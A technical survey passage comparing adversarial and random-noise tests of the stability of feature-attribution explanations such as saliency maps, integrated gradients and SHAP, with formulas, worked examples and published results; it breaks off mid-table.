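# Robustness of explanations to adversarial and to random input perturbations

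## What an attribution is and how its stability is tested

A machine-learning model that classifies images or scores loan applications outputs a label or a number without a reason. Explanation methods are meant to supply the reason afterwards, one prediction at a time, usually by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. An explanation's robustness, which many papers call stability, is the degree to which it stays the same when the input changes slightly. Some researchers test it by adding random noise to the input and measuring how much the explanation changes, while others search for the small input change that alters the explanation most.

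In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) took a picture that a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, labelled "bull mastiff" with probability 0.7308, and searched for a slightly altered version with a different explanation. The picture they found is hard to tell from the original by eye, and the network still labels it "bull mastiff", with probability 0.7307. Yet the two saliency maps, which mark the pixels that count most towards the label, look very different. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also added Gaussian noise, without any search, to a handwritten digit. The class probability again barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably.

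A change in the map that leaves the label intact harms only people who act on the map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, describe a clinician whose software calls a pathology image malignant and highlights one region, which the clinician may then study, treat or biopsy. If the software also calls a second, identical-looking image malignant but highlights a different region, the clinician cannot know which highlight to trust. Anyone able to tamper with the image could also change where the biopsy is taken. Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, give a similar example, a chest X-ray of a COVID-19 patient in which an imperceptible change alters the map but leaves the diagnosis correct. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also give a more basic reason for wanting stability, which applies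 even without an attacker. They argue that an explanation meant to describe the model around a point should stay roughly constant near that point.

### Attributions and the methods that produce them

Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for the predicted class at an input $x$ with $d$ features, which may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. An explainer is any method that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation of the model's output. An attribution is an explanation that consists of one importance score per feature, a vector $\phi(x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. Explanations can also be rules or lists of influential training examples, but nearly all the evidence on stability concerns attributions.

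*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the formulas of the main explainers in one notation, and six of these explainers recur in stability experiments. The simple gradient scores feature $i$ by the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, often in absolute value, which measures how fast the model's score changes when only that feature changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$, for example a black image, to the input $x$, and multiplies each feature's average by $x_i - x'_i$. The averaging matters where the model's output has levelled off. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, Sarpong and Commey compute a gradient of only about 0.034, although the feature accounts for the whole rise of 0.993 from the baseline at 0, which integrated gradients returns in full.

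DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but does so unit by unit. It runs both through the network and passes credit backwards according to the difference in each unit's activation. SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of the input and averages their gradients.

LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP need only the model's outputs. LIME masks random subsets of the features, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to samples similar to $x$. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which scores a feature by its average effect on the output as features are added in random order, with reference values in place of features not yet added. Both methods usually sample masks at random, so two runs on the same unperturbed input can give somewhat different attributions.

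### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ that a tester adds to the input $x$, giving $x + \delta$. Its size is commonly measured by one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size the tester allows. It needs to be reported with its norm because the same perturbation can have very different sizes under the two. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 1, up or down, gives a perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 388. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has no upper limit on its size, but when the number of features $d$ is this large, its $\ell_2$ length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$,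 which can be compared with an $\ell_2$ budget.

Ghorbani and colleagues use the $\ell_\infty$ norm because it tightly limits the change to each feature. They also require the perturbation to be prediction-preserving, meaning that the predicted class is the same at $x + \delta$ as at $x$. Jyoti and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of an *attributional attack*, which changes the explanation but keeps the prediction, unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, which changes the prediction.

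The label has to stay the same because an explanation ought to change when a change to the input turns "malignant" into "benign". In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) ask for this, and also for explanations to be insensitive to small changes that don't affect the decision. But the condition is loose. A class's probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label, and some of the change in the attribution would then reflect a real change in the model's output. The bull mastiff pair, whose probabilities differ by 0.0001, is therefore much clearer evidence than a pair that is only known to share a label.

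### The distance between two attributions

Testers also have to choose how to measure the change in an attribution. The $\ell_2$ distance $\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2$ compares the scores themselves. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the two sets of scores is to a straight line. Rank correlation compares only the order of the features. Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, while Kendall's is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that are still among the top $k$ after the perturbation.

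Take an invented loan model with ten features, whose scores sum to 1 before and after a small change to the application.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Score after | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The top four features are 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the change and 1, 3, 5 and 6 after it. Two of the original four remain, so the top-4 intersection is 2/4, or 0.5. With $k = 3$ it would be 2/3, and with $k = 1$ it would be 1. On the same numbers, the $\ell_2$ distance is 0.149, the Pearson correlation is 0.77, Spearman's coefficient is 0.83 and Kendall's is 0.73.

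An applicant who receives the four main reasons for a refusal would find half of them replaced, yet the Spearman coefficient is still 0.83, partly because features 8, 9 and 10 keep their places at the bottom. In images, rank correlation can instead overstate the change. Tens of thousands of pixels have scores near zero, and a reshuffle among them lowers the correlation even if the visible bright region stays where it was. The $\ell_2$ distance also depends on the scale of the scores, and doubles if every score doubles. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore normalise the scores of each image, so that only changes in the features' relative importance count.

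### The two tests as formulas

Let $D$ be whichever distance the tester has chosen. For correlations and top-k intersection, where 1 means no change, $D$ is 1 minus the measure. The adversarial test asks for the largest movement that any allowed perturbation can cause:

$$A(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon,\; \text{class}(x+\delta) = \text{class}(x)} D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)\big).$$

Ghorbani and colleagues pose this problem with the perturbation's size limited in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In practice, a tester searches for the maximum but may not find it, so the resulting value is a lower bound on $A(x)$.

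The random-noise test draws $\delta$ from a fixed distribution $P$, usually Gaussian, and averages:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}\, D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)\big).$$

A tester can also report a quantile, such as the movement that 95 per cent of the draws do not exceed:

$$Q_p(x) = \min\{t : \Pr_{\delta \sim P}[D(\phi(x), \phi(x+\delta)) \le t] \ge p\}.$$

An average cannot exceed the maximum over the same set, so $R(x) \le A(x)$ whenever the noise stays inside the budget and preserves the prediction. The same bound holds for every quantile.

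The choice of $P$ can matter a lot. For example, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, a 2026 paper on business decision systems, averages over noisy copies in which the noise on each numerical feature is proportional to the feature's size. A feature with value 1,000 therefore moves a thousand times as far as one with value 1, and a feature with value 0 never moves.

### Max-sensitivity, average sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate

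Most papers report stability under one of three names. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within a radius $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|.$$

It is the adversarial test with a norm for $D$ and without the condition that the prediction stay the same, so it also counts changes in the explanation that a change of class might justify. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) adapts it to explanations that return only a set of relevant features. The score is 0 if the set stays the same for every perturbation within the radius, and 1 if the explainer returns a completely different set for at least one of them.

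Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define both maximum and average sensitivity and restrict both to neighbours with the same prediction. These neighbours are points from the data set within the radius, which excludes unrealistic inputs but leaves few comparisons where data are sparse. Average sensitivity uses the mean under a distribution around $x$ instead of the maximum, so it belongs with the random-noise tests.

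The local Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input before it takes the maximum:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{0 < \|y - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|}{\|y - x\|}.$$

Suppose an explanation changes by 0.3 when the input moves by 0.01 and by 0.5 when it moves by 0.1, and no other point within $r = 0.1$ gives a larger change or a larger ratio of change to distance. Max-sensitivity is the largest change, 0.5, at the farther point. The Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio, 0.3/0.01 = 30, at the nearer point. Yeh and colleagues show that max-sensitivity never exceeds $r$ times the Lipschitz value. Here that bound is 3, six times the actual max-sensitivity.

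The gap between the Lipschitz ratio and max-sensitivity can be arbitrarily large. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the gradient is constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the borders between regions. An input at distance $t$ from a jump of size $J$ has a Lipschitz ratio of at least about $J/t$, which grows without limit as $t$ shrinks, while max-sensitivity stays finite.

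According to *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), evaluators typically estimate max-sensitivity by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing a fixed number of random perturbations and keeping the largest change in the attribution. The "max" in published tables is therefore usually the largest change sampled, which can be smaller than the true maximum. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explainers for document-reading models, samples uniform noise and computes average sensitivity from the same kind of sample. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, uses ten draws per input and states that the result approximates local sensitivity and is not an exact worst-case bound. It also divides each change by the length of the perturbation, so its "max sensitivity" is a sampled Lipschitz estimate.

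The largest change in an attribution across ten random perturbations falls, on average, at about the 91st percentile of the changes that the noise produces. It is therefore a high quantile of a random-noise test, whatever its label. An adversarial test requires a directed search for the perturbation that changes the attribution most.

None of these measures is enough on its own to identify a good explainer. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explainer that returns the same scores for every input explains nothing, yet has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible value.

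Suppose that, at full budget, one explainer's attributions change by close to 0.2 under nearly every perturbation and never by more. A second explainer's change by 0.05 almost everywhere, but by 0.9 in a narrow range of directions that noise hardly ever hits. The second has the lower average but the higher maximum. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) argues for reporting the maximum because an acceptable average can hide a single large deviation, which matters in high-stakes settings. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) supports the opposite caution, since its proof that a damaging perturbation exists does not extend to every distribution of noise. Both points concern what could happen. Derivation and experiment are needed to establish when the two measures lead to different judgements of a real explainer on a real model,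 or rank two explainers differently.

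## Why a chosen direction can move an explanation more than a random one

For a small enough change to the input, the change in the attribution is roughly the input change multiplied by a matrix. That matrix can stretch one direction a great deal and the others hardly at all. An adversarial test searches for the direction that is stretched most. Random noise is spread over every direction, so a random test gives a result close to the average stretch. The more uneven the stretching, the larger the gap between the two results.

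### How far a gradient moves over a small step

The matrix is easiest to find for the simple gradient, $\phi(x) = \nabla f(x)$, with its signs kept. Ghorbani and colleagues approximate its movement to first order as

$$\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives of the model's score. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the gradient is the same everywhere, so only a non-linear model can have an unstable gradient.

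Every such matrix has $d$ mutually perpendicular directions that it stretches, each by its own factor, and keeps perpendicular. These factors are its singular values, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_d \ge 0$, and for a symmetric matrix such as $H$ they are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ along the direction with factor $s_1$ moves the gradient by $\epsilon s_1$, the most that any perturbation of that length can. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state this result as a theorem about the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian.

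Now let the perturbation have the same length but a random direction, $\delta = \epsilon u$, with $u$ uniform on the unit sphere. If $u_i$ is its component along the $i$-th direction, the squared movement is $\epsilon^2 \sum_i s_i^2 u_i^2$. The squares $u_i^2$ add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, $1/d$. The root-mean-square movement is therefore

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|H\delta\|_2^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_d^2}{d}} = \frac{\epsilon\,\|H\|_F}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

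Here $\|H\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) use a version of this identity to save computation in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. For Gaussian $v$ with variance 1 in each coordinate, the average of $\|Hv\|_2^2$ is exactly $\|H\|_F^2$, so a few random draws can estimate the norm. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass through the network per pixel.

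Dividing the chosen movement by the random one gives the gap,

$$G = \frac{s_1\sqrt{d}}{\|H\|_F},$$

which is the largest singular value over the root-mean-square one. It lies between 1 and $\sqrt{d}$. The plain average $R(x)$ is never above the root-mean-square, so measured against $R(x)$ the gap is at least as large. With 10,000 features and a largest singular value of 1, some possible spectra give these values:

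| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Gap $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| One equal to 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Falling as $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ | 1.28 | 78 |
| Falling as $1, 1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{3}, \dots$ | 3.13 | 32 |
| 100 equal to 1, the rest 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All equal to 1 | 100 | 1 |

The comparison has to use the right matrix. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (Katende, 2026) also compares worst-case with typical stretching, by dividing the largest singular value by the median, but it takes both from the network's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of its outputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that ratio correlated only weakly with the measured instability of the gradient, and the correlation varied between training runs. This isn't surprising, because a linear model's gradient is the same at every input, even if its Jacobian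 stretches some directions much more than others.

### Two explainers whose order reverses

The same argument works for any explainer that changes smoothly with the input if we replace the Hessian with the explainer's matrix of first derivatives, $\partial \phi_i / \partial x_j$, which we call its change matrix. For example, suppose two hypothetical explainers on 10,000 features have attribution vectors of the same length at $x$, so that their movements are comparable.

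| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | one of 10, 9,999 of 0 | 10,000 of 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 100 |
| Chosen perturbation of length $\epsilon$ | $10\epsilon$ | $1\epsilon$ |
| Random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ | $0.1\epsilon$ | $1\epsilon$ |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation $\epsilon$ per feature | $10\epsilon$ | $100\epsilon$ |

A is ten times less stable than B on the adversarial test but ten times more stable on the random-noise test, with perturbations of the same length. Both tests are correct, because A moves only when the perturbation has a component along one particular direction, and in 10,000 dimensions a random perturbation's component along that direction is typically about a hundredth of its length. About 95 per cent of random draws move A by less than $0.2\epsilon$, and a draw that moves it by close to $10\epsilon$ is too rare to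 expect in practice.

Direction makes no difference for B, because every perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves it by exactly $\epsilon$. The adversarial and random tests give the same number if and only if all singular values are equal. They can still rank two explainers in the same order under a weaker condition, for example when both have the same gap $G$. They can rank them in opposite orders only if one explainer has the larger top singular value but the smaller Frobenius norm.

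An improvement on one test may also leave the other almost unchanged. Suppose a change matrix has one singular value of 10 and 9,999 of 1, and a new training method lowers the 10 to 1. The adversarial score falls by 90 per cent, but the random score falls by only 0.5 per cent, from $1.005\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) presents a theory about the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which ordinary training with a high learning rate can lower. The paper also reports gains under random perturbations, but leaves a theory of average-case sensitivity to future work. The formulas above show why a theory about the largest eigenvalue doesn't also explain average-case sensitivity.

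### Perturbations of equal length

The last row of the table shows the result of an easy mistake, which is to treat an adversary with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\epsilon$ as the same size. The noise has an $\ell_2$ norm of about $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is $100\epsilon$ here. It moves explainer A by $10\epsilon$, as much as the adversary does, so the results no longer show the hundredfold gap. For B, the noise looks a hundred times as damaging as the worst perturbation within the adversary's budget.

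This happens for any matrix. Noise of standard deviation $\epsilon$ per feature moves the attribution by a root-mean-square of $\epsilon\|H\|_F$, and $\|H\|_F$ is at least $s_1$. To first order, a comparison with these budgets can therefore never show the adversary moving the attribution more than the noise does. The noise needs a standard deviation of $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ per feature instead.

Matching random noise to an attack is simpler under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The random baseline of Ghorbani and colleagues moves every pixel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, so it has the same $\ell_\infty$ size and $\ell_2$ length as an attack that changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$. Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ stays within the budget but has only about 58 per cent of that $\ell_2$ length. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ has the full length but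 pushes about a third of the pixels over the limit.

Published noise levels need the same conversion. In their 2020 experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues add Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of the pixel range, and its length is about 55 times that, or 0.28 to 1.39 pixel ranges. They call the noisy images adversarially perturbed, although they draw the noise at random, without any search, so a reader could easily compare the results with those of an attack that uses a much shorter perturbation.

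### One neuron, then two

Explainer A may look contrived, but a single neuron behaves just like it. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the model $f(x) = g(w^\top x)$, a weighted sum of the inputs followed by a non-linear function $g$. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w^\top x)\,ww^\top$, which has only one non-zero singular value. To first order, the score of feature $i$ changes, relative to its original value, by

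$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i} = \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top\delta.$$

The attacker can change each feature by at most $\epsilon$ and wants to make $w^\top\delta$ as large as possible. The best choice is $\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which moves every feature in the direction of its weight so that all the contributions add up. This gives $w^\top\delta = \epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that this sum grows with the number of features even when the length $\|w\|_2$ stays fixed, and weight decay and data preprocessing tend to keep that length fixed.

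If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The average of $(w^\top\delta)^2$ is $\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$, so the typical size of $w^\top\delta$ is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. With 10,000 equal weights of 0.01, the length $\|w\|_2$ is 1 and the sum $\|w\|_1$ is 100. Both perturbations change every feature by the same amount, but the chosen one has a hundred times the typical effect of the random one. This advantage shrinks if a few weights dominate, and disappears if only one weight is non-zero, because then there is nothing to cancel.

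For instance, let $g$ be the logistic function, the neuron's output be 0.9, and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The chosen signs raise $w^\top x$ by 1, and the first-order formula gives an 80 per cent fall in every feature's score. The exact fall is 58 per cent, because the step is too long for the approximation to be accurate. Random signs change the scores by about 0.8 per cent.

A single neuron still can't explain the damage to real saliency maps. The formula's right-hand side is the same for every feature, so all the scores rise or fall in proportion. Their ranking stays the same, and normalising them, as Ghorbani and colleagues do in their experiments, removes the change entirely. The attack also changes the prediction as much as any perturbation of that size can, from 0.90 to 0.96 in the example.

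A model with two neurons is enough to remove both limits. Suppose that one logistic neuron takes features 1 to 5,000 as input with equal weights, another takes features 5,001 to 10,000 with equal weights, each weight vector has length 1, and the model's score is the sum of the two outputs. The weighted sums are 1.5 and 1.6. The logistic function is steeper at 1.5, so the first 5,000 features have the higher gradients. An attacker raises every feature in the first half by 0.0028 and lowers every feature in the second half by the same amount. The weighted sums become 1.7 and 1.4, so the second half now has the 5,000 highest gradients, while the score changes only from 1.650 to 1.648. If each feature is instead raised or lowered by 0.0028 at random, each weighted sum typically shifts by only about 0.003. Reversing the order would require closing the 0.1 gap between the sums, which is about 25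 standard deviations.

In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues analyze networks with one layer of such neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular. The direction that changes the gradient most runs along the weight vector of the neuron with the largest product of output weight, curvature and squared weight length. The direction that changes the prediction most combines the weight vectors of all the neurons. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in a trained network, and concluded that fragility of the explanation can be orthogonal to fragility of the prediction. More neurons also narrow the gap between the tests. If $m$ perpendicular neurons contribute equally strongly to the Hessian, it has $m$ equal singular values, and $G$ is $\sqrt{d/m}$.

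### The precedent for class labels

Researchers had shown a similar gap for predictions before anyone attacked explanations. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's decision. The smallest perturbation points along the normal to the decision boundary, and a random direction has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ along that normal. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the comparison for linear classifiers to other norms. Its figures show the adversarial perturbation spread over all pixels under $\ell_\infty$, like the sign pattern above, and concentrated on a few as the norm approaches $\ell_1$.

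Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend the result to networks with curved boundaries and add an intermediate case where the attacker can search only $m$ randomly drawn dimensions. The perturbation must then be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the best unrestricted attack. At $m = d/100$, it is almost entirely random but needs to be only ten times as long. In tests on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images each, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for every $m$ from $d$ down to $d/100$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, $d/100$ is about 1,500 dimensions, so these averages don't cover a single random direction, which Fawzi and colleagues illustrate on one sample image.

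The proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat. The boundary's curvature times its distance from the input must be below about $0.2\,m/d$, and further constants make the condition stricter when $m$ is small. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the curvature from two-dimensional slices and found that one classifier met the condition at, for example, $m = d/1{,}000$.

The result for partial search also applies to attributions. An attacker who can combine 100 random directions out of 10,000 moves explainer A by about $1\epsilon$, which is ten times as far as one random direction moves it and as far as B moves. However, the gap between chosen and random directions can be smaller for attributions than for labels. A decision between two classes depends only on the difference between their scores, so its matrix has a single row and only one non-zero singular value. Where the boundary is flat, the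 gap for labels is therefore always $\sqrt{d}$. An attribution has $d$ numbers, so its gap can be anything from 1 to $\sqrt{d}$.

### Curvature at constant output

The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the model's output is constant. If that surface is flat, the gradient points the same way everywhere on it, so an attacker who has to keep the output fixed can't change the direction of a gradient explanation. This is true of a single neuron, whose surfaces of equal output are flat.

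Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) use this picture to explain their attack in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They altered images so that the saliency map reproduced an arbitrary target, using 100 images for each of six explainers. The predicted classes never changed, and the outputs of the network (a VGG-16, a standard image classifier) moved by a median of only about 0.001. If the gradient changes direction sharply over a short distance along the surface, the surface must be strongly curved.

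To make this exact they use the normalised gradient, $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, which keeps the relative importance of the features and discards the overall scale. The rates at which $n$ turns along the surface are the surface's principal curvatures, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{d-1}$. They are the eigenvalues of the Hessian restricted to directions within the surface, divided by the length of the gradient, so the same Hessian turns a short gradient further than a long one. For two points $p$ and $q$ on the surface, and under some conditions on the region around them, the theorem is

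$$\|n(p) - n(q)\|_2 \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature in absolute value anywhere in the region, and $d_g(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path between the points that stays on the surface. On a folded surface this path can be far longer than the straight line. Two almost identical images can therefore have very different explanations either because the surface bends sharply or because the way along it is long.

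A sphere and a cylinder are geometric counterparts of explainers A and B. A sphere bends equally in every direction, so steps of the same length turn the perpendicular by the same angle, and the adversarial and random tests agree. A cylinder bends around its circumference but is flat along its length. In 10,000 dimensions, a cylinder can have one curved direction and 9,998 flat ones, so a random step goes almost entirely along the flat ones and barely turns the perpendicular. The theorem involves only the largest curvature, so it limits how much an attacker can change the explanation but leaves open whether random noise would change it at all.

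Mehrpanah and colleagues also measure only the change in the attribution's direction. They use the distance between the two normalised attributions, which is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ for an angle $\alpha$ between them, with a penalty if the model's outputs change. The one-neuron attack rescales every feature equally, so it would score zero on the distance.

### Kinks and longer steps

The first-order formula fails for ReLU networks, whose gradient changes only in jumps at the borders between linear regions. Inside a region the Hessian is zero, so the formula gives no movement for either a chosen or a random perturbation, and at a border the Hessian doesn't exist. Ghorbani and colleagues give an example of a point near a border, where a small step turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical.

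ReLU's curvature is concentrated at its kink, as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU with a sharpness parameter $\beta$, illustrates. The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1 for every $\beta$, but its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$, so a larger $\beta$ squeezes the same bend into a narrower strip. In the ReLU limit, the strip has no width and the curvature there is infinite. The Hessian at $x$ can therefore be close to zero even when a full bend lies just beyond $x$. A near-zero Hessian also gives an attacker no direction to follow, so attackers commonly replace ReLU with softplus while they search.

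A chosen direction keeps its advantage when the network has kinks. A border is locally flat, and reaching it is the same problem as reaching a decision boundary. A chosen step of length $\epsilon$ can cross any single border within $\epsilon$ of the input, while a random step of that length typically crosses only those within about $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$. However, a large network has many borders, and random noise can cross many nearby ones at once, each with a small jump in the gradient. The net effect depends on the network.

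Longer steps need the Hessian along the whole path. When the score is twice differentiable, the exact change in the gradient is

$$\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta\; dt.$$

The average Hessian now depends on the direction taken, so the direction that changes the gradient most over a long step need not be the top direction of $H$ at $x$. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues derive a bound from such an integral. If the Frobenius norm of the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path. Unlike their 2019 theorem, this bound doesn't require the output to stay exactly constant, but it gives a looser limit. With explainer A's singular values everywhere along the path, the bound equals the true worst case, $10\epsilon$, but with B's it is $100\epsilon$, which is 100 times the true worst case.

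Another way round the zero Hessian is to explain a different output. Mehrpanah and colleagues take the gradient of the negative log-probability of the predicted class instead of the raw score, which has non-zero second derivatives even in a ReLU network. The formula for its Hessian, which Wang and colleagues take from earlier work, is

$$H = W\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top,$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $W$ holds the gradient of each class's raw score as a column. With $C$ classes the middle matrix has rank $C - 1$, so $H$ has at most $C - 1$ non-zero singular values, and the gap $G$ is at least $\sqrt{d/(C-1)}$. One of the networks in Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments is a ReLU network that sorts images of 150,528 numbers into ten classes. For steps that stay within one linear region, a chosen direction must therefore move its log-probability gradient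 at least 129 times as far as a random one of the same length. Practical perturbations cross many regions, and only experiments that run both tests can establish how much of this gap is left.

### Explainers that are not gradients

Explainers such as SHAP and LIME score features by removing them. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write each such attribution as a fixed linear combination of the model's predictions on different subsets of the features. A limit on how fast those predictions change therefore limits how fast the attribution changes, regardless of the model's second derivative. If the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs, and a baseline value replaces each removed feature, the Shapley attribution changes by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$.

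For a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, a chosen direction may move the explanation no more than a random one. The simple gradient is the same at every input. SHAP with a baseline $x'$ and integrated gradients both give feature $i$ the score $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so the change matrix has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the 10,000 weights are all 0.01, all the singular values are equal, every direction moves the attribution by $0.01\epsilon$, and the adversarial and random tests give the same result. With the same weights, the gradient of the single neuron had a gap of 100 between the two tests. The general bound for the linear model is $200\epsilon$, which is 20,000 times the true maximum, and Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative.

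Attention weights, which some researchers read as importance scores in transformer models, fall outside the curvature account for another reason. A softmax usually makes them add up to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that how far an attacker can move these weights depends on how concentrated the layer's attention can become. If a layer can only spread its attention almost evenly, an attacker can shift the weights only a little, whatever the Hessian of the model's output.

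## What random-noise tests measure and miss

A random-noise test needs only a source of noise and enough computing time to run the model and the explainer repeatedly. It works for any explainer because it uses no gradients or search. Most scores from these tests estimate an average. Others are called maximums, but for images with thousands of pixels, the largest value found in a few dozen draws can be far below the true maximum.

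### One run of the test

Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise to ten copies of a photograph. The model assigns one copy to a different class, so the tester discards it and computes saliency maps for the other nine. Their distances from the original photograph's map are 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.15, 0.11, 0.13, 0.10, 0.31 and 0.12. The mean is 0.14 and the largest is 0.31. The tester can use either as the photograph's score, and then averages the scores of many photographs.

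As the number of draws $n$ grows, the mean distance settles on a fixed value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the largest distance can only stay the same or rise. A tester who draws 500 copies will therefore tend to report a larger maximum than one who draws ten, even with the same explainer and model, so two published maxima are comparable only if they come from the same number of draws.

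Discarding copies changes what the tester estimates, because the remaining noise no longer follows the original distribution. An input near a decision boundary may lose half its copies, so a careful tester reports the share discarded along with the score. For explainers that sample at random, such as LIME, the tester also has to explain the unperturbed input several times, or the explainer's own variation will be counted as a response to the noise.

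### Noisy digits and a maximum over 50 draws

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran a very small random-noise test, applying several explainers to one MNIST digit and three copies of it with Gaussian noise added. The explanations changed most for LIME and for occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. Some of LIME's changes may have come from its own sampling. They also conclude that explainers that only query the model are less stable than gradient-based ones. This conclusion rests on their Lipschitz estimates, since three copies of one digit couldn't support it. They obtained the estimates by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results so far to choose the next point to try.

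In a larger test, Yeh and colleagues drew 50 random points within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 around each image, scaled every explanation to length 1, and kept the largest distance from the original explanation. They averaged this distance over 50 images. In the first column below, the explanation is the gradient or the averaged gradient itself. In the other three, it is multiplied by the pixel values, as in the usual form of integrated gradients with a black baseline.

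| Explainer | MNIST | MNIST, times input | CIFAR-10, times input | ImageNet, times input |
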